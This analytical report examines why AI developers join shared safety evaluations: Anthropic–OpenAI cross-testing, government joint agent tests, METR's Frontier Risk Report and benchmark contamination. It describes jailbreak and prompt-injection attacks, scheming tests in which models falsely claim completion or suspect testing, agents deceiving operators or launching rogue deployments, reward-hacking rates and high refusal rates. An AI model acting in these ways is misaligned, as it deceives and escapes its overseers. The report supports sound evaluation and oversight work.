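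In another test, the model had to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer. The most effective attack was a calm message from a supposed fellow tutor who wanted to evaluate the model's teaching, and it fooled all but one of the models. o3 tended to give in to appeals to authority or kindness, such as an urgent exam deadline. Sonnet 4 resisted those but was more likely to accept claims that the tutoring rules had changed. Such comparisons could help a developer by showing that a weakness in its own model is avoidable.

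The third group of tests measured hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI asked the models for facts about real people and, in a separate test, asked them short factual questions, without letting them look anything up. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. On the questions about people, they refused almost ten times as often as o3 and o4-mini. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but both o3 and o4-mini also hallucinated more.

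On the short questions, refusals varied a lot by subject:

| Model | Refusals, history | Refusals, music | Correct when it did answer, music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 33 per cent | 62 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 per cent | 81 per cent | 25 per cent |

The ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Claude's caution therefore reduced the number of errors but did not make the answers it gave more reliable. OpenAI considered a refusal better than a wrong answer, but noted that refusing so often makes a model less useful. It also said that web access makes the test almost trivial for current models.

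Finally, OpenAI tested for scheming by running 13 artificial scenarios 100 times each. In one, it gave the model an impossible programming task and checked whether the model would falsely claim to have finished. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates of scheming. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off. OpenAI had developed almost all the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, but it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

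### What the companies say they learned

OpenAI mostly describes Anthropic's results as confirming its own findings. Its tests had already suggested that its reasoning models were more robust than its other models, and Anthropic's results supported this. The weaknesses Anthropic found in misuse and sycophancy were generally problems OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI did find it valuable that Anthropic tested areas outside OpenAI's usual range, including whistleblowing and the quasi-spiritual language that some models drift into during very long conversations. It also concluded that better shared software and more standardisation would make future exercises easier, and said that bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI could be particularly helpful with this.

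In its report, OpenAI repeatedly mentions improvements in GPT-5, which it launched in early August, but does not say that Anthropic's findings caused any of them. The exercise probably had little influence on that model, because testing ended only about a month before the launch and OpenAI says that reducing sycophancy was already a major effort.

Anthropic is a little more positive about what it learned. It says that it got new evidence about its models' limitations from OpenAI's results, and found many ways to improve its own evaluations by testing unfamiliar models. The trouble with tool use is an obvious example. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly better than Opus 4 on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy, and it changed its system prompts to reduce sycophancy further. It doesn't attribute these improvements to OpenAI's tests either.

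Neither company identifies a specific flaw that it found through the other's tests and then fixed, so CAISI's bilateral testing of ChatGPT Agent provides stronger evidence of useful learning. The comparison is a little unfair, because CAISI was looking for security flaws, which engineers can often patch quickly. A tendency to flatter users is harder to trace and may take a new round of training to correct.

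But Anthropic was unenthusiastic in its report about doing more of these exercises, and one would expect companies to want more if learning were their main reason to join. Anthropic was happy to have taken part, but expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing. They take a lot of organising, and the testers often need expertise in models they do not know well. Anthropic thought that publishing its test materials might be easier to scale up, and it was already releasing SHADE-Arena, its blackmail scenarios and its auditing agent. Any developer can use these without signing an agreement with Anthropic, and can keep the results to itself.

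### Limits on what they could learn

Both companies tested only models that had already been released. A developer would learn most from a rival's tests before release, when it can still retrain the model or delay the launch. By the summer of 2025, the models had been in public use for some time, and Anthropic said this gave it some assurance that major surprises were unlikely. The companies may have limited the tests to released models to protect trade secrets or because of competition law.

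The restriction also means that either company could have done much of this testing as an ordinary customer, if the other's terms of service allowed it. The agreement added relaxed filters, permission to run the tests, and an exchange of results before publication. These are useful, particularly the relaxed filters, but OpenAI gave UK AISI much more in the same year.

Anthropic's decision to cut off some of OpenAI's access shows another limit. It announced the decision on 1 August, after the testing had ended and before the results came out. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic had discovered that OpenAI engineers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to test GPT-5. OpenAI said it used its API access for standard industry benchmarking and to improve safety. The two companies still published their findings together later that month, so their cooperation evidently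 continued.

The dispute shows how hard it is to separate safety testing from competition, and both companies have to worry about this more when the tests reveal more.

### The talks in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to testing each other's models again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September 2026, and other outlets relayed the details. The companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short item from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

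Reports differ on what happened next. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported on 22 September that the negotiations were continuing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cited a podcast summary saying that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This second account is third-hand, from an article mainly about Microsoft's share price, but it fits The Information's headline better than Rai's does. Neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement or published a second round of results by December 2026, and there is no sign that a third developer has joined them.

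The proposed terms were hardly more ambitious than those of 2025. They still excluded unreleased models, so each company would again have received the results too late to influence a launch. The promise not to keep data would have reassured both sides, but it could also have reduced what they learned, because researchers often reread old transcripts to improve a test or check whether a new model repeats an old mistake.

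Ehsan suggests that the companies' lawyers may have been the obstacle. If a developer releases a model after a rival has warned it of a danger, the warning is written evidence that the developer knew of the risk. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar idea for cross-testing, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". This is a serious objection to the learning explanation, because a developer may sometimes prefer not to know about a risk.

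However, the same objection applies to bilateral testing. An evaluator's private report can also end up in court, and OpenAI has received many warnings from CAISI, UK AISI and METR. A warning from a rival might be more damaging because the rival has an interest in publicising it. But nobody has shown that liability caused the talks to fail, and ordinary disagreements over staff time or wording could explain the failure.

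### Other ways to learn the same things

Developers can find blind spots without a competitor's help. OpenAI used almost the same argument for its four embedded assessments in November 2026. In a statement quoted by ITPro, it said that deep access would help outsiders "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Those assessments are bilateral in practice, so the wish to learn doesn't by itself explain why a developer would choose a shared exercise.

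Developers also learn from published research. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 in which it argued that tests with a single prompt can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could read the paper and change their own tests. Kumari also reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies, so the problem Anthropic described in 2025 remains. Each company also decides which of its methods to publish and when.

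Developers can also learn how they compare with rivals from assessments published by outside organisations. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for many developers' models, including how often the models cheat on a task by exploiting gaps in the way it is scored. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a rate of 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. Google DeepMind could learn from the result that it has a problem without joining an evaluation exercise, though it would need the transcripts to understand why.

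A competitor can still offer private tests that it has refined against its own models and does not intend to publish. This gives developers a reason to join a shared exercise only if they believe their rivals' private tests are better than what they can read or buy. The 2025 results probably did not convince either company that the other's tests were much better.

### The government institutes' joint exercises

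Government AI institutes and similar offices held their own shared exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. These exercises are fairly good evidence of what evaluators can learn by working together, but much weaker evidence about developers.

The first two exercises used the open-weight models Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and Gemma 2 from Google. One conclusion was that small changes in method can have a large effect on the results. If two institutes word the instructions differently or use different settings, they may disagree about the same model for reasons unrelated to its safety.

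The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are models that plan a series of steps and use software tools to carry out a task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity.

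For fraud and leaks, the institutes used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three kinds of task:

- A user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. To pass, the agent has to refuse.
- A user makes an innocent request, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if the instruction does not succeed, but fails if it refuses the innocent request.
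- A user makes an innocent request that could go wrong, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contains a password. The agent should leave out the sensitive part or ask what to do.

Most of the tasks came from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The institutes had to adapt some tasks written for chatbots, changing "write instructions to do x" to "do x". Two models acted as agents. Two other models judged the results, and people who knew the languages checked them.

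The agents' pass rate in English was around 40 per cent. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one agent and 35 per cent for the other. In an earlier exercise, which used conversational tasks, the highest pass rates were about 99 per cent. Some failures had little to do with safety, because in the third kind of task an agent also failed if it could not use the tools properly. UK AISI also cautions that the dataset was small and that the two exercises used different models and topics.

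The automatic judges were unreliable too. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and in most languages they were more lenient than the humans. This matters for the Anthropic–OpenAI exercise because both companies relied heavily on automatic scoring, but the judges here were different models and the tasks were harder to score than a single answer.

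The cybersecurity team ran two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking problems, Cybench and InterCode, changing one setting at a time from the same starting point. Doubling the text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. The agents had also run into faults in the virtual machines (simulated computers) on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were.

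An evaluator working alone could easily have missed some of these problems. The institutes divided the languages and the analysis among themselves, and several read transcripts of tests that others had run. This is good evidence that several teams generally find more problems than one team does.

The inclusion of models from Meta, Mistral and Google in the first two exercises is poor evidence that developers want to take part. The models were open-weight, so the companies did not have to agree and could not easily have refused, even if they expected to look bad.

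The third exercise did include two closed models, one of the two agents and one of the two judges, which the institutes call only Model A and Model C. The listed participants are all government bodies. Seah and colleagues cite developers' statements about which languages each model supports, which suggests that they may have relied on public documentation. They could have bought ordinary access to the closed models, and the published accounts don't mention anything extra from a developer, such as relaxed filters. Hiding the models' names also makes the results less useful to their developers, who can learn from the methods but can't tell from the report which failures were their own.

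### Public red-teaming events

Developers have a more active role in public red-teaming events, though they usually supply little more than access to a model. At DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked models that eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to make available on a shared platform. The developers gained a much wider range of testers than any of them employs, but a visitor with less than an hour is unlikely to find the kind of flaw that took UK AISI months of work with OpenAI to uncover.

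The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked developers to submit working applications to the pilot of ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. The pilot combined tests of the models with red teaming and trials by ordinary users. Testing an application this way can show a developer how its product behaves in realistic use without requiring it to reveal how the underlying model works.

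Singapore's red-teaming challenge in late 2024 looked for cultural bias, with testers from nine Asian countries working in their own languages as well as English. Outside testers can help here because a developer's team in California could easily overlook a stereotype that is obvious to someone in Jakarta or Seoul. They tested Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. The last three were open-weight, so the organisers could have tested them whether or not their developers wanted to learn from the exercise.

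## The view that developers join when a common evaluator keeps their secrets apart

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they protected their secrets by using only public models, which limited what they could learn. On this view, developers will join a shared exercise, and even give a common evaluator access to unreleased models, if they trust the evaluator to keep their secrets from one another.

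The main evidence for this view is METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026.

### How METR ran the exercise

METR had evaluated individual models for years, usually just before their launch. Its work on GPT-5 in 2025 inspired it to try a larger exercise, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). METR would assess each company as a whole, then combine the results into a public report on whether the industry in aggregate posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems. METR could not answer that question by assessing a single developer, so it had reason to want several in the same exercise.

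METR then negotiated agreements with the companies, with help from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so the four companies probably signed within a few months of the plan becoming public. METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended. It presumably spent much of that time writing the private reports and agreeing on what it could disclose.

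Each company let METR read its models' raw chains of thought and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its own staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. Some of this was very sensitive. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), which covers the months to June, mentions information about the models' architecture and incidents that companies had reported to METR privately.

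METR also ran its own tests, using six benchmarks, four of which it had developed, and eight open-ended tasks, such as working out how to mimic sunlight. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR collected 44 incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks, deceived their operators, or both. The incidents came from published documents, the companies' private reports and METR's own tests.

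METR wrote the public report, which is more than 300 pages long, after it had written its private reports and the companies had decided what it could disclose. A week before publication, it sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, and it made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. But the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment robust against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

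### Who took part

The four named participants are the companies that stayed until the end. METR let any company leave silently until that company approved the release of its information, so a fifth could have started and dropped out without readers knowing.

Amazon and xAI are notably absent from this exercise. METR says it has worked with Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and xAI has given METR access to models and free use of them. METR may not have asked the two companies to join, or they may have declined or left partway.

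The participation of Google and Meta is more informative. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on individual models or groups of models, published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR wrote twelve in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. Google and Meta do not appear on the list, but they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the shared exercise.

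This is modest evidence that the shared format attracted developers that bilateral testing with METR had not. However, Google and Meta may have worked with METR without a published report. Google DeepMind has also accepted other outside scrutiny, letting AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, conduct an audit. Google and Meta may also have joined mainly because their two rivals had and because an industry report without them would have looked bad.

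### How METR keeps the secrets apart

According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), which METR published the day after the assessment began, every non-public model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its answers, and they use a separate, secret copy of METR's code.

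METR also tries to prevent accidental hints. A researcher who says that METR does not have access to a certain model may reveal, by elimination, that it has access to another. Meeting titles can appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and a bet on a public prediction market can give away inside knowledge. METR warns its staff about these risks, makes new employees practise answering awkward questions, and keeps a log of slips and near misses.

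These barriers work best when each team needs to know about only one developer's model. In a shared exercise, some people have to read information from all four companies to draw conclusions about them as a group, so the developers have to trust those people's discretion as well as METR's computer systems. METR's rules on public comments help a little. Staff may compare two models' scores on a particular test, but outside official publications they should avoid saying, for example, that no laboratory is close to being able to do some task. A rival could take such a remark as a hint about unreleased models.

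### Why rivals might accept this arrangement

The most obvious attraction of a common evaluator is that competitors don't pass secrets directly to each other. In November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended heavy redactions in a later METR report about Anthropic alone. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that revealing what was driving Anthropic's progress "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic did show METR this material, which it could hardly have shown to OpenAI's researchers.

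However, McCandlish was worried about publication. A common evaluator can stop secrets from passing privately between participants, but competitors can still read the public report. Keeping secrets apart therefore only helps developers if they also control what the evaluator publishes about them, as they did in METR's exercise.

Equal terms may also have helped. METR asked all four companies for the same kinds of material and gave them the same rights to redact and to leave. In bilateral testing, an unusually open developer can look worse than a secretive one because its evaluators found more. The shared exercise reduced this problem but did not remove it. In a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started, a METR researcher had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its AI agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's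 *Updates* page. METR included the findings in the shared report, so readers learned about weaknesses at Anthropic that the other three companies may have had too. METR did not run a comparable test at OpenAI until the summer.

The timing was also convenient for developers, because METR's exercise wasn't tied to any launch and a bad result would not delay a product. METR separated the exercise from launches and designed it to be repeated periodically because it thinks a company's internal use of AI can be dangerous whether or not a release is near. It considers periodic assessments of companies much more promising for judging the risk of misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its release. But a periodic bilateral assessment could be just as convenient, so the timing doesn't explain why a developer would want its rivals there.

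Shared blame is a better explanation for that. METR's main conclusion was about agents at the participating companies in general, and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. The headline of Secure AI Now's article about the report mentions "frontier AI models" but no company. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic alone in November, ETV Bharat and Infobae both named the company in their headlines. Infobae's was *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), or "Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI". A company's communications staff would notice the difference, although a few headlines do not prove much and the two reports had different subjects.

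The companies were only partly anonymous. METR named all four participants, and Secure AI Now quotes statements from the report that METR attributed to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For example, Google said that its staff used AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code". Statements like this are not embarrassing, and a company had to approve any non-public information about itself before METR could include it.

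METR says that its work depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot, including the decision to let companies leave silently. This partly confirms that METR designed the exercise to keep developers comfortable, but what METR thought developers needed may differ from what persuaded them to join. They may have wanted the private reports, or expected governments to demand something similar soon.

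### What readers lose

METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". Any company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it admits was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those removals individually. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, nobody had redacted anything else that was important to its conclusions.

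METR also held back in its own judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, as any careful author would. But METR also says that its relationships with the companies made it less inclined to challenge redactions.

The right to leave silently is a more serious weakness. The company with the worst private report has the strongest reason to leave, and if it did, the published report would make the industry look safer than it was. There is no sign that this happened in 2026, but readers of the report could not have ruled it out, and the same would be true of any future exercise with this rule.

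The lack of comparisons also has a drawback. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, and a customer or regulator choosing between developers would want to know more about those differences. Ranking the companies would have given the worst one a reason to improve, but it would also have given any company that expected to do badly a reason to stay away.

One reader commented beneath METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This was fair in early 2026, when nothing obliged the four companies to take part. METR answers that it got more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in any of its earlier evaluations for companies. It also says the access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. So the concessions to the companies seem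 to have produced something valuable for the public, even if they make the report hard to check.

### Who pays

The participants paid METR nothing, because it does not accept compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. According to METR, most of its money comes from donations by foundations and individuals. UK AISI is among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

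METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a lot. In March 2026 a thief used a stolen METR access key to consume about $600,000 worth of usage over three weeks, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. METR did not notice sooner partly because the developer was not charging it for usage. A developer could put pressure on METR by withdrawing this free use, although METR now has enough money from other sources to replace at least some of it.

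Other evaluators disagree about payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in larger and older industries. AVERI's position is close to METR's. It refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, and it took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research. Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested pooled industry funding as one way to finance audits at a larger scale.

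Pooled funding would suit a common evaluator, because no single developer could threaten to stop paying. But the developers would have to agree on each one's share and on who chooses the evaluator. METR avoided these negotiations by raising the money itself. In late 2025 it said that each of its three main programmes, including risk assessment, could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Four large AI companies could easily afford that between them, so money is probably not the main obstacle to more such exercises.

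### Comparison with METR's bilateral work

In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and said that it did not yet have formal access commitments from any company. Later agreements, unlike the shared exercise, gave companies a right to approve some of METR's reports.

Some of METR's bilateral work has also been fairly transparent. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave it additional non-public material. METR published both its original review and an updated version, so anyone can see what changed, and recommended that readers use the original.

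The best comparison is METR's assessment of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though it thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The report covers only Anthropic, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

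Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and used it much more heavily than the participants in the shared exercise seem to have done. According to Infobae, METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions.

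| | Earlier evaluations of one model | Shared exercise, February to March 2026 | Assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | What one model can do | Risks from AI agents inside four companies | How much AI speeds up one company's progress |
| Company's control over the text | Approval of some reports | Approval of its own non-public information only | Right to redact non-public information |
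| Important evidence removed | Hard for outsiders to tell | None, according to METR, except where the report notes it | Most of the most useful evidence, according to METR |
| Main finding about a named company | Yes | No, about the participants in general | Yes |

The two subjects are too different to show that developers disclose more in a shared exercise. The reasons for a company's rapid progress are among its most valuable secrets, and Anthropic would probably have redacted them from a shared report too.

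The shared format has one advantage for disclosure. If one of four companies reports an embarrassing incident, METR can describe the incident without saying where it happened. In a report about Anthropic alone, METR can protect the company only by deleting the information. Anonymity works less well when a detail identifies the company, and with only four participants, rivals who know the industry may often be able to guess which one it was.

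The bilateral report was more useful in another respect, because it gave a public estimate for a named company, which readers can compare with the company's own claims. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-times acceleration, and METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

### Reliance on one small organisation

Several rivals must trust a common evaluator at the same time, and few organisations have that trust. In 2026 METR ran the shared exercise, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and, in November, began an embedded assessment at OpenAI. If one of these companies fell out with METR over a bilateral project, it might also refuse to join the next shared exercise.

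METR is also an attractive target for thieves, because a break-in there might expose several companies' secrets at once, rather than the one company's secrets exposed by a break-in at a single developer. The most sensitive information METR holds includes the companies' training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March, someone stole an access key. The theft began on a server that a researcher had set up privately, and it affected only public models. The incident in May was more worrying. Hackers who appeared to want money, and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models, spent some time probing METR's systems. During the same period, METR had accidentally left a fault in one of its public websites that could have let an outsider see some unpublished results from sensitive models. An independent security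 researcher found and reported the fault.

METR called both incidents near misses and found no evidence that anyone obtained sensitive information in either. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems. The incidents show that a developer's secrets can be at risk even if everyone at the evaluator keeps their promises. METR is not necessarily less secure than the developers, which have had security failures of their own.

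### A second round

In May 2026 METR said it tentatively planned to run a similar process late in the year. The next exercise on its list is with Anthropic alone, and no second shared exercise appears to have begun by December. METR has since published a proposal for how developers could work with it to inform the public about loss-of-control risks. The proposal covers analyzing internal incidents, systems for controlling AI agents, and AI's effect on the speed of research, any of which a developer could take up on its own.

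Four large developers have accepted a common evaluator once, on terms that let any of them leave without anyone finding out. If the same companies returned after METR stopped allowing secret withdrawals or began publishing comparisons, that would be much stronger evidence that they joined because they trust METR rather than because joining carried so little risk.

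## The fear that shared tests leak or lose their force

A shared exercise can expose the tests as well as the developers' secrets. Good tests are expensive to write, and a test measures little once models have trained on its questions. On this view, developers and evaluators keep their best tests out of shared exercises, or don't take part at all, because they expect sharing a test to make it less useful.

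The fear covers three separate losses, which fall on different people.

A test leaks when its questions reach the people who train the models, or end up in the training data unnoticed. The test's owner loses what it spent on writing the questions, and people who rely on the scores draw the wrong conclusions. Developers that kept the questions out of their training data also suffer, because their models look worse beside a contaminated rival. The developer of the contaminated model gets an inflated score, but can't rely on it when deciding whether the model is ready.

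Contamination can make a model look safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, because the model may have learned to refuse only those particular requests. But in a test of a dangerous skill such as hacking, contamination makes the model look more dangerous, which its developer has a strong reason to avoid.

Dilution happens when participants settle on tests that they all accept, which tend to be easier or less revealing than the best ones available. This mostly hurts readers of the results and developers that joined to find their own blind spots, though a developer with a weak model may gain. Suppose each of eight developers may veto the tenth of the questions on which its own model did worst. The vetoes could remove up to 80 per cent of the questions if the models have different weaknesses. If the models all do worst on the same questions, only 10 per cent are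 removed, but those are probably the ones the public would most like to keep.

A developer loses an advantage when its private tests help its rivals. OpenAI's 2025 tests of Claude, for example, included conversations that its red-teamers had found by attacking OpenAI's own models. A rival that sees such conversations can look for the same weaknesses in its own models without paying anyone to find them. The rival and its customers benefit, and the public does too if the rival fixes a weakness. A government may therefore want the sharing that the developer wants to avoid.

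### How questions get out

The most obvious way for a test to leak is through shared files. If eight organisations hold a test, a careless employee at any of them can post it publicly. Someone may then copy the questions into a larger collection under another name, and a developer that later downloads the collection may not recognise them.

Tests can also leak through published examples, which readers need to judge a test but which can end up in training data. Bowman and colleagues print one of the instructions that Anthropic gave its automated auditor, about a wealth management firm that wants to move clients into risky investments to raise its fees. OpenAI's companion report includes several attempts to trick Claude into revealing a password. The owner of a test with hundreds of examples loses little by publishing a few. Epoch AI has published 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, according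 to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Leaks through the tested company's own servers are the hardest to prevent. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare AI tests with the SAT, the American university entrance exam. A student sees the exam once, under supervision, and forgets most of it, but testers must send the full text of every question to a model that runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can log it.

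How long developers keep these logs depends on the contract. The security-data company Axoflow reports that Anthropic and OpenAI normally delete what customers send through the API within about 30 days, but that Anthropic keeps material for up to two years if it breaks the usage policy. Red-teaming questions are likely to look like violations, so they may stay on the servers longest. A developer may store them only to detect abuse and not train on them, but the evaluator usually has no way to check.

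ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on visual puzzles, divides its puzzles according to the risk of leakage. It sends its "semi-private" puzzles to commercial models through their APIs and accepts that some may leak over time. A separate private set of 120 puzzles never goes to those companies, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls it "theoretically free from leakage". Most of the models that people want to compare are available to ARC Prize only through an API, so their scores come from the semi-private set.

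The published terms of joint exercises barely cover these risks. Bowman and colleagues do not mention an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI about storing the questions or training on them, though the companies may have had one. The deal the companies reportedly discussed in 2026 would have included a promise not to keep each other's data. The government institutes avoided the problem in their first exercise by using public tests on an open-weight model, which evaluators can run on their own computers.

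### A worked example

Suppose k organisations each receive a copy of a secret test, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it. If the leaks are independent, the chance that the test stays secret is 0.95^k, which is about 90 per cent for two organisations and 66 per cent for eight. If the eight use the same test in three rounds, with the same risk each time, the chance falls to about 29 per cent.

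The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real organisations differ in how careful they are. Their leaks may also not be independent, for example if several of them use the same contractor. For a given risk per organisation, such links make the test more likely to stay secret. In the extreme case, where either every organisation leaks or none does, the chance that the test stays secret through a single round is 95 per cent however many organisations join.

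A leak changes the scores only if the questions reach a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of the questions, then a random quarter of them leak and it can solve every leaked one. It could already solve 40 per cent of the leaked questions, so it gains the other 60 per cent, which raises its overall score by 15 percentage points to 55 per cent. An uncontaminated rival that solves half the questions would now rank below it.

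This calculation assumes that training on a leaked question always works and doesn't help with the other questions. The effect also depends on which questions leak. If the model could already solve all the leaked questions, its score would stay at 40 per cent, but if it could solve none of them, its score would rise to 65 per cent. A random leak of the same size would raise a stronger model's score only from 80 to 85 per cent, so contamination that affects every model makes the gaps between them look smaller.

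### What happened to SWE-bench

OpenAI's 2026 audits of two programming tests provide detailed evidence of contamination, but they also found many faulty questions, which are a different problem.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. Each gives a model a description of a real fault and the code from before it was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

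OpenAI checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details that a model could know only from its training. Because GPT-5 could see the correct fix, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure it had not revealed too much. All three models being questioned could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a problem's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

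OpenAI gives examples from each model but no overall rate, so its audit doesn't reveal how much contamination raised anyone's score.

To audit the test for faulty questions, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems, or roughly 16 per cent of the whole test. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the hidden tests accepted only fixes written in a particular way, such as with a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that nobody had asked for.

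Faults of this kind lower scores by rejecting correct answers. Contamination raises scores, and it can also help a model pass a faulty question. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting with a specific name, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from a later version of the software. A programmer who had not seen that version would have had to guess. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

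OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But the best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months, and OpenAI later audited this test too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these (27.4 per cent of all the tasks) to be broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 (34.1 per cent) to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

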